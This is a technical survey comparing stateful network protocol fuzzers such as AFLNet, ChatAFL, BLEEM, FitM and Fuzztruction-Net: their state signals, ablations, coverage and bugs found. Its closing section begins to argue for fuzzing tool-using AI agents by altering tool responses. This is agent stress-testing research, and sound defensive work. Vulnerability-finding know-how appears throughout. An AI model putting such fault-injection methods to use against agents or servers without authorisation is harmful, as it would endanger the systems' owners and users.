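SMGFuzz, by Liu, Shen and Zhou, reverses the order of the choices by picking a sequence for its code coverage and then a state within that sequence. In four 24-hour runs on each of 11 servers, it covered 12.48% more edges (jumps between blocks of code) than AFLNet on average. Nearly all of the gain came from Kamailio, where coverage rose by 46%. On the other ten servers together, SMGFuzz covered 18,066 edges and AFLNet 18,048. When Liu, Shen and Zhou removed SMGFuzz's FAVOR-like rule for choosing the state, the average gain only fell to 12.19%.

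### Looking for the state inside the server

If better selection rules make so little difference, the problem may be the labels. Meng and colleagues also suggest that response codes may define state poorly for some servers.

Response codes can merge different states, as with the two NLST requests. Web servers are an extreme case because they use code 200 for almost any successful request. Codes can also split one state into several. A logged-in FTP client may get 257 for MKD, 500 for an unknown command and 501 for a bad argument. AFLNet puts each reply in a separate node, even though the client is still logged in and can send the same commands as before.

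*APFuzz* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. In its tests, AFLNet's graph of LightFTP had about 24 nodes and 184 transitions. A fuzzer that read the variable LightFTP uses to track the session, instead of response codes, found four nodes and eight transitions.

Natella's *StateAFL* (2021) is one of several fuzzers that look for the state inside the server. It tracks the server's memory allocations and network traffic, and takes snapshots of data that stays in memory for a long time, leaving out short-lived data such as the text of the current request. It then gives each snapshot a fuzzy hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when the data changes little, so similar snapshots can count as the same state. The tester doesn't have to write rules for reading responses, but taking the snapshots slows the fuzzer down.

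*Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) presents SGFuzz, which uses variables in the source code to track a session's state. Programmers often store this state in an enumerated variable, whose possible values they list by name, such as INIT, READY and PLAY. SGFuzz records each change to these variables and builds a tree of the resulting sequences. Two sessions that get identical responses can therefore end up on different branches.

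Programmers also use enumerated variables for things other than protocol state, such as error codes and configuration settings. SGFuzz reduces this noise by pruning the tree and adjusting how much effort it spends on each sequence. But Wang and colleagues found no variables that fit SGFuzz's rule in the source code of LightFTP, Bftpd and Dnsmasq.

Ba, Böhme and colleagues built SGFuzz into LibFuzzer, an existing greybox fuzzer that doesn't track states, which makes their comparison of the two informative. SGFuzz found stateful bugs and reached the same branch coverage about twice as fast as LibFuzzer. It also found 12 new bugs. These results are better evidence for state feedback than anything in the AFLNet ablations, but the states come from the program's own variables rather than from response codes. The paper also reports that SGFuzz covered 260 times as many sequences of state transitions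 as AFLNet, but this is less informative because SGFuzz seeks out those sequences and AFLNet doesn't observe them.

NSFuzz searches the loop in which the server receives and handles requests for variables that the code there both reads and sets to fixed values. Testers can also mark the right variables by hand, which Wang and colleagues consider necessary because the automatic search makes many mistakes. The automatic search suggested 58 variables for Kamailio, where people had picked five, and found none for Live555. Knowing where the loop starts also lets the fuzzer tell when the server is ready for the next message, so it doesn't have to wait as long.

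Wang and colleagues' proposed fuzzer, APFuzz, collects every variable that fits NSFuzz's rule or a broader version of SGFuzz's, which can produce thousands of candidates. To narrow these down, it records their values during 30 minutes of fuzzing with AFLNet. It favours variables that take between three and nine different values, discards any that take more than 10,000, and gives priority to those with "state" in their names.

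This filter addresses the problem seen with DCMTK and OpenSSH by removing variables that would give too few or too many labels. But it would also remove a login flag with only two values, even though being logged in is the most important distinction in an FTP session. The filter left no variables on three servers, so Wang and colleagues used NSFuzz's manual choices instead.

### What the alternatives gain

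Wang and colleagues tested several of these fuzzers under the same conditions, with five 24-hour runs on each of 13 servers. They included HNPFuzzer, a version of AFLNet that saves time by exchanging messages through shared memory. Because HNPFuzzer still uses response codes, it helps separate the effect of speed from the effect of a new definition of state.

| Fuzzer | Source of the state label | Runs per second, relative to AFLNet | Branch coverage, relative to AFLNet | Unique crashes on three servers |
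|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFLNet | response codes | 1 | baseline | 8 |
| HNPFuzzer | response codes | 4.88 | +3.13% | 8 |
| StateAFL | hashed memory | 0.88 | −0.34% | 12 |
| NSFuzz | variables in the request loop | 7.20 | +8.56% | 12 |
| APFuzz | filtered variables | 5.19 | +10.03% | 13 |

NSFuzz and APFuzz, which track state with variables, do much better than AFLNet, which uses response codes, but they also run five to seven times as many tests per second. APFuzz also uses a language model to find the fields in binary messages so that it can alter them separately. Wang and colleagues don't test any of these changes by itself, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from using variables.

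The state labels seem to have contributed little to some of the largest gains. APFuzz covered 36% more code than AFLNet on Dnsmasq, 16% more on TinyDTLS and 15% more on forked-daapd. These are three of its four best results, but its graph for each of these servers had only one state, and a fuzzer can't use a single state to choose between sequences. HNPFuzzer, which used response codes and faster communication, gained almost as much on Dnsmasq (34%). Without Dnsmasq, APFuzz's average gain would be 7.9%, slightly below NSFuzz's 8.8%.

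On DCMTK, at least, a server whose response codes reveal almost nothing, the lack of state labels was not what limited AFLNet's coverage. AFLNet's graph of the server had four nodes and three transitions, while StateAFL's had about 22 nodes and 42 transitions, yet StateAFL covered only 0.45% more code than AFLNet. NSFuzz and APFuzz each found about seven states and covered about 2% less code than AFLNet.

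The strongest evidence for looking inside the server comes from Exim. StateAFL, NSFuzz and APFuzz covered 42% to 46% more code than AFLNet on Exim, while HNPFuzzer covered only 5% more. Speed can't be the reason, because StateAFL was slower than AFLNet and HNPFuzzer was about as fast as NSFuzz. StateAFL's state graph for Exim had about 45 nodes, while NSFuzz's had six and APFuzz's had four. It would be surprising if such different state labels led to nearly the same improvement, so the three fuzzers may share some other advantage on Exim. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the cause. Exim also accounts for StateAFL's respectable average, since StateAFL covered 3.9% less code than AFLNet on the other 12 servers.

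The crash counts are more favourable to internal states. The fuzzers that use them found 12 or 13 crashes each, while the two that use response codes found eight each. HNPFuzzer's extra speed didn't increase its total. But the totals are small and come from only three programs, Dnsmasq, TinyDTLS and Live555. TinyDTLS is the only one on which StateAFL, NSFuzz and APFuzz all found more crashes than both fuzzers that use response codes. AFLNet found as many as those three on Live555, and HNPFuzzer did on Dnsmasq.

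Wang and colleagues also tested SGFuzz against AFLNet. It covered 39% less code than AFLNet on Live555 and 33% less on OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. SGFuzz can outperform LibFuzzer and still trail AFLNet because AFLNet and LibFuzzer differ in much more than their use of states. Only the comparison with LibFuzzer shows what SGFuzz's state tracking adds, because those two fuzzers are otherwise similar.

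The AFLNet baseline in these tests may differ from the one Meng and colleagues describe. It recorded 90 transitions on OpenSSH, while Meng and colleagues' version with both kinds of feedback recorded 30,481. Its counts are close to those of their variant with code feedback only, at 175 versus 171 on Bftpd, 184 versus 179 on LightFTP, and 255 versus 251 on ProFTPD. The AFLNet that Wang and colleagues ran may therefore have kept sequences only when they reached new code, and used response codes just to choose where to alter them. If so, their comparison does not test whether response codes help in deciding which sequences to keep.

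### Testing without access to the server's code

All these alternatives need access to the server's internals, so none of them can test a server that the tester can reach only over the network. SGFuzz, NSFuzz and APFuzz analyse the source code, and StateAFL adds instructions to the server to observe its memory. Liu, Shen and Zhou make a similar point about the limits of methods that analyse the program or its memory.

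Any client can read response codes, though using them takes some work for each protocol and some protocols have none. A tester who sees only the replies can't use code coverage as feedback, so the relevant comparison is between response codes and no feedback. In that comparison, the codes clearly helped on half of the servers, saved time on two more, and did not reduce code coverage on the rest.

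## ChatAFL and the use of a language model to reach new states

AFLNet uses response codes to choose where to alter a session, but the codes don't indicate what to send there. It makes its variants from recorded traffic, so a type of request missing from the recording will probably never appear. ChatAFL, a 2024 extension of AFLNet, gets the missing material from a language model whose training text includes the public specifications of common protocols. *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing*, by Meng, Mirchev and colleagues, describes using the model to supply message templates, extra seeds and, when the search stalls, new messages.

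The ChatAFL paper's main example is the Real Time Streaming Protocol (RTSP), which Live555 implements. A SETUP request moves the server from the INIT state to READY, and a PLAY request then moves it to the PLAY state. PAUSE returns it to READY, and TEARDOWN ends the session. The standard also has a RECORD state, for clients that send a stream to the server.

### Message templates

Before fuzzing starts, ChatAFL uses the language model to get a template, or grammar, for each type of request. The prompt contains two example templates, one for RTSP's PLAY and one for GET, the request that fetches a web page, followed by an instruction to write templates for all RTSP client requests. It includes two examples because a model given only one may copy it too closely. Each template keeps keywords fixed and uses a placeholder for each part that may change. In the PLAY template, the placeholders stand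 for the stream's address and the values of four header fields, including the session identifier and the time range.

The model's answers vary between attempts, so ChatAFL queries it five times and keeps the majority answer. To see how reliable the templates were, the researchers collected 50 answers and compared them with templates that two team members had written by hand from the specification. Each of the ten real request types appeared in at least 42 answers, while two invented types appeared once each. A majority vote removes inventions that rare. Omissions are more of a problem because 15 of the 50 answers left out the optional time range in PLAY. At that rate, three or more of five independent answers would omit it about one time in six. The vote also can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, because it only compares the model's answers with each other.

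When ChatAFL alters a request, it finds the matching template and usually changes only the values. An altered PLAY request, for example, still looks like a PLAY request, so the server is less likely to reject it at the first format check. The rest of the time, ChatAFL uses AFLNet's ordinary operations, since malformed messages can also expose bugs.

### Missing request types

The templates also give ChatAFL a list of request types to compare with its seeds. The recorded traffic for Live555 contained only four of the ten types: DESCRIBE, SETUP, PLAY and TEARDOWN. The researchers found none of the other six in the seeds that AFLNet and NSFuzz had generated.

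ChatAFL uses the language model to insert missing request types into a recorded sequence, two at a time. One prompt in the paper contains a DESCRIBE, a SETUP and a PLAY request, with an instruction to add SET_PARAMETER and TEARDOWN in the right places. The model returns all five requests, with the new ones at the end.

In a test of 100 inserted requests, the model put 99 where the standard allows them, and Live555 accepted 55% of the requests. Another 20% were ANNOUNCE and RECORD requests, which Live555 doesn't support. The remaining 25% had the wrong session identifier, because the server generates a new one for each session. When the researchers added the server's replies to the prompt, the model copied the correct identifier and the server accepted these requests too.

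### Prompting the model when the search stalls

ChatAFL counts the altered sequences that produce nothing new. A crash, a new state or transition, or new code coverage resets the count to zero. If the count reaches 512, which takes about ten minutes, ChatAFL treats the search as stalled and queries the language model.

Suppose the prefix is a SETUP request, to which Live555 has replied "200 OK". ChatAFL prompts the model for the next client request that would move the server to another state, giving it the protocol's name, both messages, and a real request from the seeds to show the format. The model will probably write a PLAY or RECORD request. ChatAFL puts this in the middle of the sequence, replacing the request it would otherwise have altered, and sends the result to the server. To limit the cost, it allows at most 128 prompts that lead to nothing new.

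ChatAFL doesn't take a vote among the model's answers to these requests. It also sets the model's temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1.5, compared with 0.5 for templates and seeds. Variety is useful here because a bad suggestion does little harm.

To find out how often the suggestions work, the researchers prompted the model 100 times in each of the four RTSP states:

| Server's state | Request changes the state | Request is valid but changes nothing | Request is wrong for this state |
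|---|---|---|---|
| INIT | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| READY | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| PLAY | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| RECORD | 69% | 30% | 1% |

However, a request that changes the state may lead to a state the fuzzer has already reached. The prompt doesn't list the states already explored, so the model may well generate TEARDOWN, which takes the server back to INIT.

### The 2024 results

Meng, Mirchev and colleagues compared ChatAFL with AFLNet and NSFuzz on the six servers in ProFuzzBench that use text-based protocols. They ran each fuzzer ten times per server, for 24 hours each time, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. On average, ChatAFL covered:

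| Measure | Gain over AFLNet | Gain over NSFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| State transitions | 47.60% | 42.69% |
| States | 29.55% | 25.75% |
| Code branches | 5.81% | 6.74% |

The paper identifies states by response codes. This puts NSFuzz at a disadvantage in the first two rows, because NSFuzz looks for new values of the server's internal variables instead. The code coverage figures don't have this problem, and they show a much smaller gain.

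ChatAFL also reached AFLNet's final number of transitions 48 times faster on average, but most of that average comes from Live555, where it was 229 times faster. The median across the six servers is about six times faster.

ChatAFL found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, seven of them in Live555. AFLNet found three of the nine and NSFuzz found four, and neither found any others. One of the flaws in Live555 appears only if the client sends SETUP, PLAY, PAUSE and then PLAY again. The server frees memory while handling PAUSE, then uses it when handling the second PLAY. The recorded traffic had no PAUSE request, and neither AFLNet nor NSFuzz produced one in any run. ChatAFL had one from the start because the language model had added it to the seeds.

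### Which component carries the gain

The researchers also switched on the three additions one at a time, starting from AFLNet. The table shows how many percentage points each addition contributed to the gain in branch coverage, along with the full system's gain in transitions.

| Server | Gain in transitions, full ChatAFL | Templates | Extra seeds | Stall prompts | Total gain in branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
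| Live555 | 91% | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.89 | 2.38% |
| ProFTPD | 43% | 3.63 | 1.64 | 2.72 | 7.99% |
| Pure-FTPd | 30% | 6.67 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 7.39% |
| Kamailio | 30% | 0.60 | 1.64 | 4.78 | 7.02% |
| Exim | 73% | 2.36 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 3.89% |
| forked-daapd | 19% | 4.67 | 0.26 | 1.25 | 6.18% |
| Average | 48% | 3.04 | 0.82 | 1.95 | 5.81% |

Templates account for about half of the average gain in code coverage, and stall prompts for a third. Templates helped little on Live555 and Kamailio because these servers accept requests with missing or incorrect header fields. The extra seeds made little difference on Pure-FTPd, Exim and forked-daapd, whose recorded traffic already included nearly every request type.

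Templates add the most code coverage on average, but on Exim and ProFTPD the improvement was consistent only with the stall prompts. With templates alone, a randomly chosen run had a 52% chance of covering more code than an AFLNet run on Exim and a 60% chance on ProFTPD. The extra seeds raised these figures only to 58% and 63%. With the stall prompts added as well, every run on both servers covered more code than every AFLNet run.

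The ablation measures only branch coverage, so it doesn't show which addition produced the 48% gain in transitions. Branch coverage can't stand in for transitions, because Live555 and Exim had the largest gains in transitions but the smallest in branches. The ablation also has no variant that sends a random well-formed request when the search stalls, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the model using the earlier exchange to choose a message and how much comes from adding any valid message.

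### Later comparisons

In later tests, ChatAFL again found more transitions than AFLNet but did not cover more code. Wang and colleagues ran it on eight text-protocol servers, five times each, and it recorded more transitions than AFLNet on all eight, about 35% more on average. But it covered 2.13% fewer branches. On the six servers that the original ChatAFL paper also used, it covered 4.2% fewer branches on average, whereas that paper reported a gain of 5.81%.

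Much of the difference comes from Kamailio, the server where stall prompts had helped most in 2024. ChatAFL covered 24% less code there than AFLNet. HNPFuzzer, which uses no language model, also covered 17% less there in these tests, so the language model may not be the cause of ChatAFL's lower coverage. On the other seven servers, ChatAFL covered 1% more code than AFLNet on average. It found five crashes in Live555, as many as AFLNet, including one that no other fuzzer in the comparison found within 24 hours.

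In *MultiFuzz*, Maklad, Wael and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the model's answers by giving it the specification. They broke the RTSP standard into 445 short statements and had their system look up the relevant ones before each prompt. In three runs on Live555, MultiFuzz covered 0.9% more branches and 2.3% more transitions than ChatAFL, though ChatAFL covered more code in one of the runs. For a protocol as well documented as RTSP, looking up the specification seems to add little to what the model learned in training. ChatAFL also covered 90% more transitions than AFLNet in these runs, which reproduced its 2024 result on Live555.

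ChatFuMe reduces the cost by having the model write a program instead of individual messages. The program generates random sequences of message types, and the model revises it based on which types fail most often. *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) reports that ChatFuMe made 16 calls to the model in an hour and used 5,980 tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. ChatAFL made 160 calls and used 216,596 tokens. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the two fuzzers' coverage, so it isn't clear whether ChatFuMe tests as thoroughly.

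ChatAFL did worst of the fuzzers compared in *SemFuzz* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026). SemFuzz uses a language model to extract rules from a protocol's specification, sends messages that each deliberately break one rule, and checks whether the server reacts as the specification requires. Across seven programs, it found ten vulnerabilities that developers confirmed. BLEEM, which tracks states from network traffic without a language model, found five. ChatAFL found one, even though Sun and colleagues had upgraded it to GPT-4o.

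The gap is smaller than it looks because ChatAFL could run on only two of the seven programs, both web servers. On those two, SemFuzz found four vulnerabilities, BLEEM three and ChatAFL one. All of them were in the same server, and to test it ChatAFL had to run on Windows without AFLNet, the fuzzer it is built on. Still, the result shows a limit of ChatAFL, which uses the language model to reach new states but relies mostly on crashes to detect bugs. It can therefore miss a bug when a server mishandles a forbidden message but keeps running.

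### Protocols the model knows less well

The other five programs in that test use binary protocols, whose messages consist of packed numerical fields instead of the readable keywords that ChatAFL's templates depend on. ChatAFL's developers designed it for text-based protocols with public specifications and warn that it may do worse on proprietary ones.

In *AFL-ICP*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this limit on binary protocols that control industrial equipment. They gave AFLNet and ChatAFL the same code for splitting messages and reading states, so the two differed only in how they fuzzed. On libmodbus, which implements the common Modbus protocol, ChatAFL did slightly better, averaging 22.6 states to AFLNet's 20.6. On OpENer, which implements the more complicated EtherNet/IP, ChatAFL reached only 33.8 states to AFLNet's 54.2, with about the same branch coverage. The researchers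 think the model had too little knowledge of the protocol and misdirected the search, so ChatAFL mostly exercised shallow error-handling code.

Their own fuzzer, AFL-ICP, gives the model a structured version of the specification and has the model write seeds before fuzzing starts. It reached 65.4 states on OpenER. When the researchers gave the model only the protocol's name, its seeds sharply reduced code coverage on another server, libslmp2, because many were invalid. Plain text extracted from the specification also gave unreliable results. The EtherNet/IP specification is 1,444 pages long, and much of the essential detail is in tables and diagrams that simple text extraction scrambles.

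A model can also infer a protocol's state machine from the server's source code. *Inferring State Machine from the Protocol Implementation via Large Language Model* (2024) presents ProtocolGPT, which retrieves the relevant parts of the code and gives them to a model. Its precision was above 90% on six servers, and it found differences between servers that implement the same protocol. This approach doesn't rely on the model's memory of a specification, but it requires access to the source code.

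### Testing the model's suggestion on the server

A wrong suggestion from the language model does limited harm in ChatAFL because the fuzzer never records the model's prediction of the server's state. ChatAFL sends the suggested request and keeps the sequence only if it passes AFLNet's usual test. A wrong prediction wastes a prompt and a test run, but the state graph still contains only transitions that the server made.

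This test can also miss a good suggestion. SETUP and PLAY share the status code 200, so ChatAFL may discard a PLAY request that changed the state, unless the request also made the server run new code. The model chooses its message from the full text of the exchange. But only the server's reply can show that the state is new, and ChatAFL reduces that reply to a three-digit code.

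## Fuzzers that test the client by altering the server's replies

AFLNet and ChatAFL take the client's place and test the server. A tool-using agent is the client of its tools, so fuzzers that alter what a client receives are closer precedents for testing it. BLEEM alters messages on the connection between client and server. FitM saves the state of both programs partway through an exchange and fuzzes them in turn. Fuzztruction-Net changes how one program runs so that it sends faulty messages to the other.

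### BLEEM: a fuzzer between client and server

In *Bleem* (2023), Luo, Yu and colleagues start with a working client and server. The tester gives the client BLEEM's network address instead of the server's, and BLEEM forwards messages in both directions, altering some of them. An older fuzzer, AutoFuzz, also intercepted messages between a client and a server (*Language-Based Protocol Testing*, 2025). But AutoFuzz inferred its state machine once from recorded traffic, while BLEEM updates its graph after every run.

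Protocols such as TLS, which encrypts web traffic, and SSH put fresh random values into each handshake, so a message saved from one session usually fails in the next. BLEEM avoids this problem by using live messages, in which the real client and server fill in the current values.

After each run, BLEEM collects the messages that the client and server sent. It ignores the altered copies that it sent itself, because only the programs' own output reflects their state. It then reduces each message to its type by keeping only the fields whose values come from a short, fixed list. In QUIC, a protocol for fast encrypted connections, this drops the connection identifier, for example, which is a new random number in each session. Finally, BLEEM joins consecutive messages from the same sender under one label. A normal QUIC handshake gives four labels:

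| Label | Sender | Message types |
|---|---|---|
| a | client | Initial[CRYPTO] |
| b | server | Initial[CRYPTO, ACK] and Handshake[CRYPTO] |
| c | client | Initial[ACK] and Handshake[CRYPTO, ACK] |
| d | server | 1-RTT[APPLICATION_CLOSE] |

A state combines the message that one party is about to send with the last message from the other party. With C for the client, S for the server and ∅ for no message, the handshake becomes:

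⟨C(a) | S(∅)⟩ → ⟨S(b) | C(a)⟩ → ⟨C(c) | S(b)⟩ → ⟨S(d) | C(c)⟩

BLEEM defines a state using only the latest message from each side, because a complete history would produce too many states. Using both sides' messages lets it distinguish situations in which the server's reply is the same. For example, a server may return the same error to two different unexpected client messages, but BLEEM records two states.

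### How BLEEM chooses what to alter

Each arrow in BLEEM's graph records a message type and what BLEEM did to the message. BLEEM can forward the message unchanged, alter some of its fields, repeat it, or send it out of order. In the paper's notation, b ⊕ σP means altering fields in the server's first reply. BLEEM doesn't record the exact alteration, so the same arrow can lead to different states in different runs, and BLEEM can't always reproduce what it found.

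After a run, BLEEM follows the run's states through the graph from the start and adds any state or arrow that is missing. It chooses the next run in two stages:

1. If there is a state where it hasn't yet tried one of its operations, it follows known arrows to that state and applies the operation there.
2. Once it has tried every operation in every known state, it walks through the graph from the start and takes the least-used arrow at each state, until it reaches a state with no way onward.

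AFLNet's FAVOR rule also rewards states that have led to discoveries. BLEEM's rule only counts how often it has used each arrow.

If a message arrives that isn't of the expected type, BLEEM picks at random whether to apply the planned operation to that message or to a recent message of the expected type that it has kept.

Luo and colleagues demonstrate the method on mvfst, Facebook's implementation of QUIC. BLEEM forwarded the client's first message and altered fields in the server's reply. The client then resent its first message with a new packet number, which made the server run code for copying packets that were still awaiting acknowledgement. That code had a known problem. The run added four states to the graph, and BLEEM went on to find an average of 410 more states beyond them. None of the five other fuzzers in the comparison triggered this behaviour in ten 24-hour runs. To do so,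 they would have had to produce two valid opening messages with the same connection identifier and the right packet numbers, which the real client did by itself.

### BLEEM's results

Luo and colleagues ran BLEEM and the other fuzzers on 15 programs, ten times each, for 24 hours. BLEEM covered 28.5% more branches than Peach on average, 35.7% more than AFLNet and 23.4% more than SGFuzz. The paper's abstract gives the largest gain, 174.93%, which is far above these averages. The other fuzzers can test only one side, usually the server, so these figures count only the server's code and don't measure how well BLEEM tests clients.

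BLEEM also found 15 new vulnerabilities, ten of which received CVE identifiers. Peach found eight of the 15 and AFLNet six. At least one of the 15, a memory error in mms_client_connection.c, seems to be in client code.

The researchers measured the selection rule's contribution by replacing it with random selection and keeping the rest of BLEEM. The full version covered 5.7% more branches on average than the random one, counting both client and server. The median gain was only about 3%, and the gain exceeded 10% on just four of the 15 programs. So most of BLEEM's lead over other fuzzers probably comes from altering live, valid messages rather than from choosing well among states.

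The selection rule's largest gain was 17%, on OpenSSH, where response codes had added little to AFLNet's final coverage. BLEEM's graph of this server had 104 states and 171 transitions, while AFLNet had recorded more than 30,000 transitions. This is limited evidence from one server, but it suggests that message types can be a usable state signal where response codes are not.

BLEEM needs a working client and server, and a parser that can identify the fields in their messages. It doesn't need source code or measurements from inside either program. For parsing, it uses Scapy, a packet library that covers more than 140 protocols, and one of the researchers added basic support for QUIC and SSH in about six hours. In a separate test on firmware from four device makers, BLEEM found all four known flaws, taking 72 minutes on average to find the slowest. Peach also found all four, but took up to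 652 minutes.

### FitM: fuzzing client and server in turn

BLEEM has to repeat the whole exchange to reach a late message. *FitM* (Maier, Bittner and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by saving snapshots, which are copies of a running program that the fuzzer can restore later. It takes a snapshot whenever a program has sent something and is about to read the next message.

FitM works in generations that alternate between the two programs. An FTP server speaks first, so testing starts with the client:

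| Generation | Program under test | Messages it starts from | Output passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | client, waiting for a greeting | the server's greeting | user names |
| 2 | server, waiting for a user name | the client's output | password requests and errors |
| 3 | client, waiting for a reply to the user name | the server's output | passwords and other commands |

In the first generation, FitM restores the client's snapshot many times, each time with a differently altered greeting. It keeps the greetings that make the client run new code and removes redundant ones. It then runs the client on the remaining greetings and uses the messages the client sends as seeds for fuzzing the server in the second generation. If a greeting also leads to new output, FitM lets the client continue to its next read and saves a snapshot there for the third generation.

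FitM gets feedback from both the client and the server. It uses code coverage to choose which altered messages to keep, and it saves a new snapshot only if both the program's path through its code and its output are new.

Each snapshot usually leads to more than one other, so the number of snapshots would grow exponentially. To limit this growth, FitM fuzzes only a random sample of fixed size in each generation and drops outputs whose text closely resembles one it already has. At each step, it also has a 2% chance of returning to the first generation, which helps it escape when both programs keep sending each other the same error.

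A second problem is that the client and server can get out of sync. For instance, if an altered greeting stops the client from sending a user name, the server never requests a password, and the next client snapshot has no suitable reply to start from. FitM therefore also uses the other program's output from an earlier and a later generation.

Maier and colleagues compared FitM with AFLNet on LightFTP in a 15-hour session. FitM's longest exchange had ten round trips between client and server, twice as many as AFLNet's. But FitM covered only 4.7% more basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch), with about 268 times as many executions. Each of those executions ran only one step of an exchange, however, and about half tested the client.

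FitM found no crash in the LightFTP server, but it found a previously unknown buffer overflow in the client paired with it, the FTP client from GNU Inetutils. A reply from the server caused the client to write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. This is direct evidence, though from a single client, that altering a server's replies can expose a client bug.

FitM needs only the compiled client and server, not their source code. But the tester must be able to run both in FitM's emulator, so it couldn't test a client against a server on someone else's machine.

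### Fuzztruction-Net: faults inside the peer

BLEEM and FitM both alter a message after the sender has produced it. *No Peer, no Cry* (Bars, Schloegel and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this often fails. The first is that the receiver rejects the message if the change breaks a checksum or the encryption.

*Protocol Prying* (2026) reports the same problem with AIRFUZZ, a fuzzer for file-transfer protocols such as Apple's AirDrop. The fuzzer's first versions altered data after compressing it, and the receiver accepted less than 1% of the altered data because the checksum no longer matched. Later versions altered the data before compressing it.

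The second reason is that the sender has no record of the change. Suppose a server chooses an encryption method and the fuzzer changes that choice in transit. The client switches to one method and the server to another, and neither can read the other's next message. If the change instead happens inside the server, before it acts on its choice, both sides switch to the same unusual method and the exchange continues.

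Fuzztruction-Net puts faults inside one of the two programs, which Bars and colleagues call the "weird peer". To test a client, it changes how the server runs. It can change a value as the server reads or writes it, reverse a condition, force a different branch, skip a function, or call another function in its place. The server then encrypts the faulty message and adds the checksum as usual.

A program has thousands of places where such a fault could go. Fuzztruction-Net tries a few changes at each place, without first analysing which places are promising, and keeps the changes that make the other program, the target, run new code. A seed is a list of places, each with the bytes that determine the fault there. The fuzzer alters these bytes, adds places, or combines two lists. Some faults break the encryption, but these end the exchange early and reach little code, so the fuzzer soon stops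 choosing them.

Fuzztruction-Net's only feedback is the target's code coverage. It doesn't examine either program's messages or infer a state. It needs the weird peer's source code, and the prototype also compiles the target with coverage measurement. A tester therefore can't use it on a messaging app, for example, if only the company that runs the server has the server's code.

### What Fuzztruction-Net found in servers and clients

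Bars and colleagues compared Fuzztruction-Net with AFLNet, SGFuzz and StateAFL on nine servers, with ten 24-hour runs each. Fuzztruction-Net covered 16% more code on average than the best of the other three, and its largest gain was 56%, on the web server Nginx. It was ahead on six servers, tied on Live555 and behind on two, DCMTK and the messaging server Mosquitto. It found nine of the ten bugs discovered in these tests, while SGFuzz found three.

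The exceptions fit the explanation. Mosquitto's messages are short and simple, and more than half of the ones the fuzzers generated were under 32 bytes, so a fast fuzzer can produce valid ones by chance. When the researchers turned on encryption, as real installations normally do, the other fuzzers stalled but Fuzztruction-Net did not. When they turned on a Live555 login that uses a new random value each time, the other fuzzers never logged in, even though their seeds included a recorded successful login.

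Fuzztruction-Net also tested four clients and found bugs in all of them:

| Client | Program with injected faults | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| curl (file downloads) | Nginx | a null pointer error and a failed assertion |
| OpenSSH | Dropbear | use of a server key after the client had freed its memory |
| Dropbear (secure remote login) | Dropbear | a failed assertion |
| LibreSSL (encrypted connections) | LibreSSL | an attempt to print key material after freeing it |

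These five bugs are the best evidence in this group of studies that faulty replies expose errors in well-tested clients. Most of the programs in the study already had their own fuzzing tests. Bars and colleagues describe their fuzzer as the first for network applications that can test both servers and clients, but FitM had found its FTP client bug two years earlier.

The Fuzztruction-Net paper also argues that tracking protocol states helps little if the receiver rejects most altered messages. Its results support this, since Fuzztruction-Net tracks no states and beat three fuzzers that do. But the researchers didn't test a version with state feedback, so tracking states might still help once the receiver accepts the messages. They also couldn't test against BLEEM because its code wasn't available.

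### A simple baseline against AFLNet

*InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026) compares three ways of handling state when a fuzzer can alter messages in both directions. The tests use simulators that run all the communicating devices in one program. The targets are OpenThread, which implements a wireless protocol for connected devices, and the Wi-Fi and LTE models of ns-3, a research simulator.

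InterceptFuzz saves each sequence of messages that reached new code as a path in a tree. To test a later point, it replays the path unchanged and alters the next message. It identifies a state by this path and uses code coverage from all the simulated devices as feedback. The developers had to change 6 to 21 lines in each target.

They compared it with a version of AFLNet and with Concat, a simple fuzzer that joins all the messages with separators and alters the result as a single input. The protocols have no response codes, so the researchers gave AFLNet a label for each reply's message type. This resembles BLEEM's labels, but without the second party's message. The table shows the median number of branches each fuzzer covered beyond those in a normal, unaltered run:

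| Target | InterceptFuzz | Concat | AFLNet with type labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThread | 4,281 | 3,969 | 1,689 |
| ns-3 Wi-Fi | 867 | 755 | 233 |
| ns-3 LTE | 547 | 525 | 614 |

The differences on LTE are not statistically significant. On the other two targets, AFLNet covered less code than Concat in every run, even though Concat does not track state. AFLNet also found none of the seven new kinds of crash in OpenThread, while InterceptFuzz and Concat each found all seven.

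This result counts against using message types as a state signal, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect. The AFLNet version uses a different fuzzing engine from the other two, and the researchers didn't run it without the labels. It also ran a third as many tests per second as Concat on OpenThread, though the two were equally fast on Wi-Fi. Siroš and colleagues couldn't explain why AFLNet never got past the stage where a device joins the network.

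The comparison between InterceptFuzz and Concat has fewer confounding differences because both use the same engine. Replaying a known path before altering a message gave 8% more additional branches on OpenThread and 15% more on Wi-Fi. Concat was ahead at first on both targets, and InterceptFuzz overtook it only after adding new paths to its tree.

When a fuzzer alters messages in both directions, a crash may depend on a change to a message that the crashing device itself sent. An attacker at the other end couldn't make that change. Siroš and colleagues recommend fixing such bugs anyway, because a different sequence might trigger them without it.

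### Failures that don't cause a crash

Like ChatAFL, these fuzzers mainly look for crashes and memory errors, so they record no failure if a client accepts a false reply and carries on. Luo and colleagues suggest that BLEEM could also check its state traces against rules supplied by the tester. For example, a server using Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, should answer when a client offers to turn on an option. A missing answer would show up in the graph as a transition to the wrong state, and they cite a real flaw of this kind. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* describes a more thorough method that checks individual parts of each message but requires a complete formal specification of the protocol.

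## The argument for carrying the method over to agents

AFLNet plays the client and sends altered requests to a server. A fuzzer for agents would take the place of the tools and alter their responses, and the agent would be the program under test. The rest of AFLNet's loop carries over like this:

| Role | AFLNet testing LightFTP | A fuzzer testing a booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program under test | the server | the language model and the application around it |
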